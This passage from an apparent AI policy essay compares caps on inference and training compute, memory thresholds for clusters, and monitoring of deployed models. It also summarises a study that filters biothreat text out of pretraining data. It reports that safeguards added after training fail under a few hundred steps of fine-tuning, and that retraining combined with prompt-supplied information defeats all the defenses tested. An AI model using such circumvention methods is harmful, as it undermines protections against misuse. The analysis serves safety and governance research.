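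A cap on the compute used to run a model would affect how the model acts more directly than a cap on training compute, because extra attempts at a problem make a model more reliable, as they did for VibeThinker-3B. Ansari's companion paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covers compute used to run a model.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is one of the few numerical limits that anyone has proposed. At peak speed, and at two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 40 billion active parameters could generate 1.25 billion tokens per second within that limit, enough for 25 million copies generating 50 tokens per second each. The limit would therefore bound how many agents run at once, but not how capable each one is.

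Enforcing a lower limit would be difficult. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or restrict models in use and found that major providers already have the underlying technology for 15. He rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. His ratings cover commercial services, not models that people run on their own machines.

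Scher and colleagues count a cluster as large if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, whatever their speed. They included this threshold to prevent hidden training across several small clusters, but it also affects how much a model can know, because every stored parameter takes up memory even when it is inactive. At 16 bits each, 1,280 gigabytes hold 640 billion parameters, and training needs several times more memory than storage alone. A FLOP cap restricts inactive parameters much less.

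Developers concerned about a particular kind of knowledge can leave it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with text related to biological threats. A small classifier decided whether to remove each document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two and skipped the classifier, so the filter used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. A stricter version removed every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the total.

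The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on a test of related but harmless biology, but their other abilities were no worse. They still lacked the knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

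By the usual formula, each of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a fortieth of MIRI's cap. The unfiltered model still answered half of the four-option biology questions correctly, twice the rate of guessing. None of the proposed caps would have prevented the model from learning this material, while the filter removed it with almost no downside. A cap removes facts according to how rarely they appear in text, whereas a filter can select them by subject.

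Filtering, like any limit on what a model knows, is weaker when the model can search for what it lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material helped against this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also doesn't reduce a model's ability to plan or persist, and wasn't meant to, so an agent that lacks some knowledge of biology is still as good at everything else.
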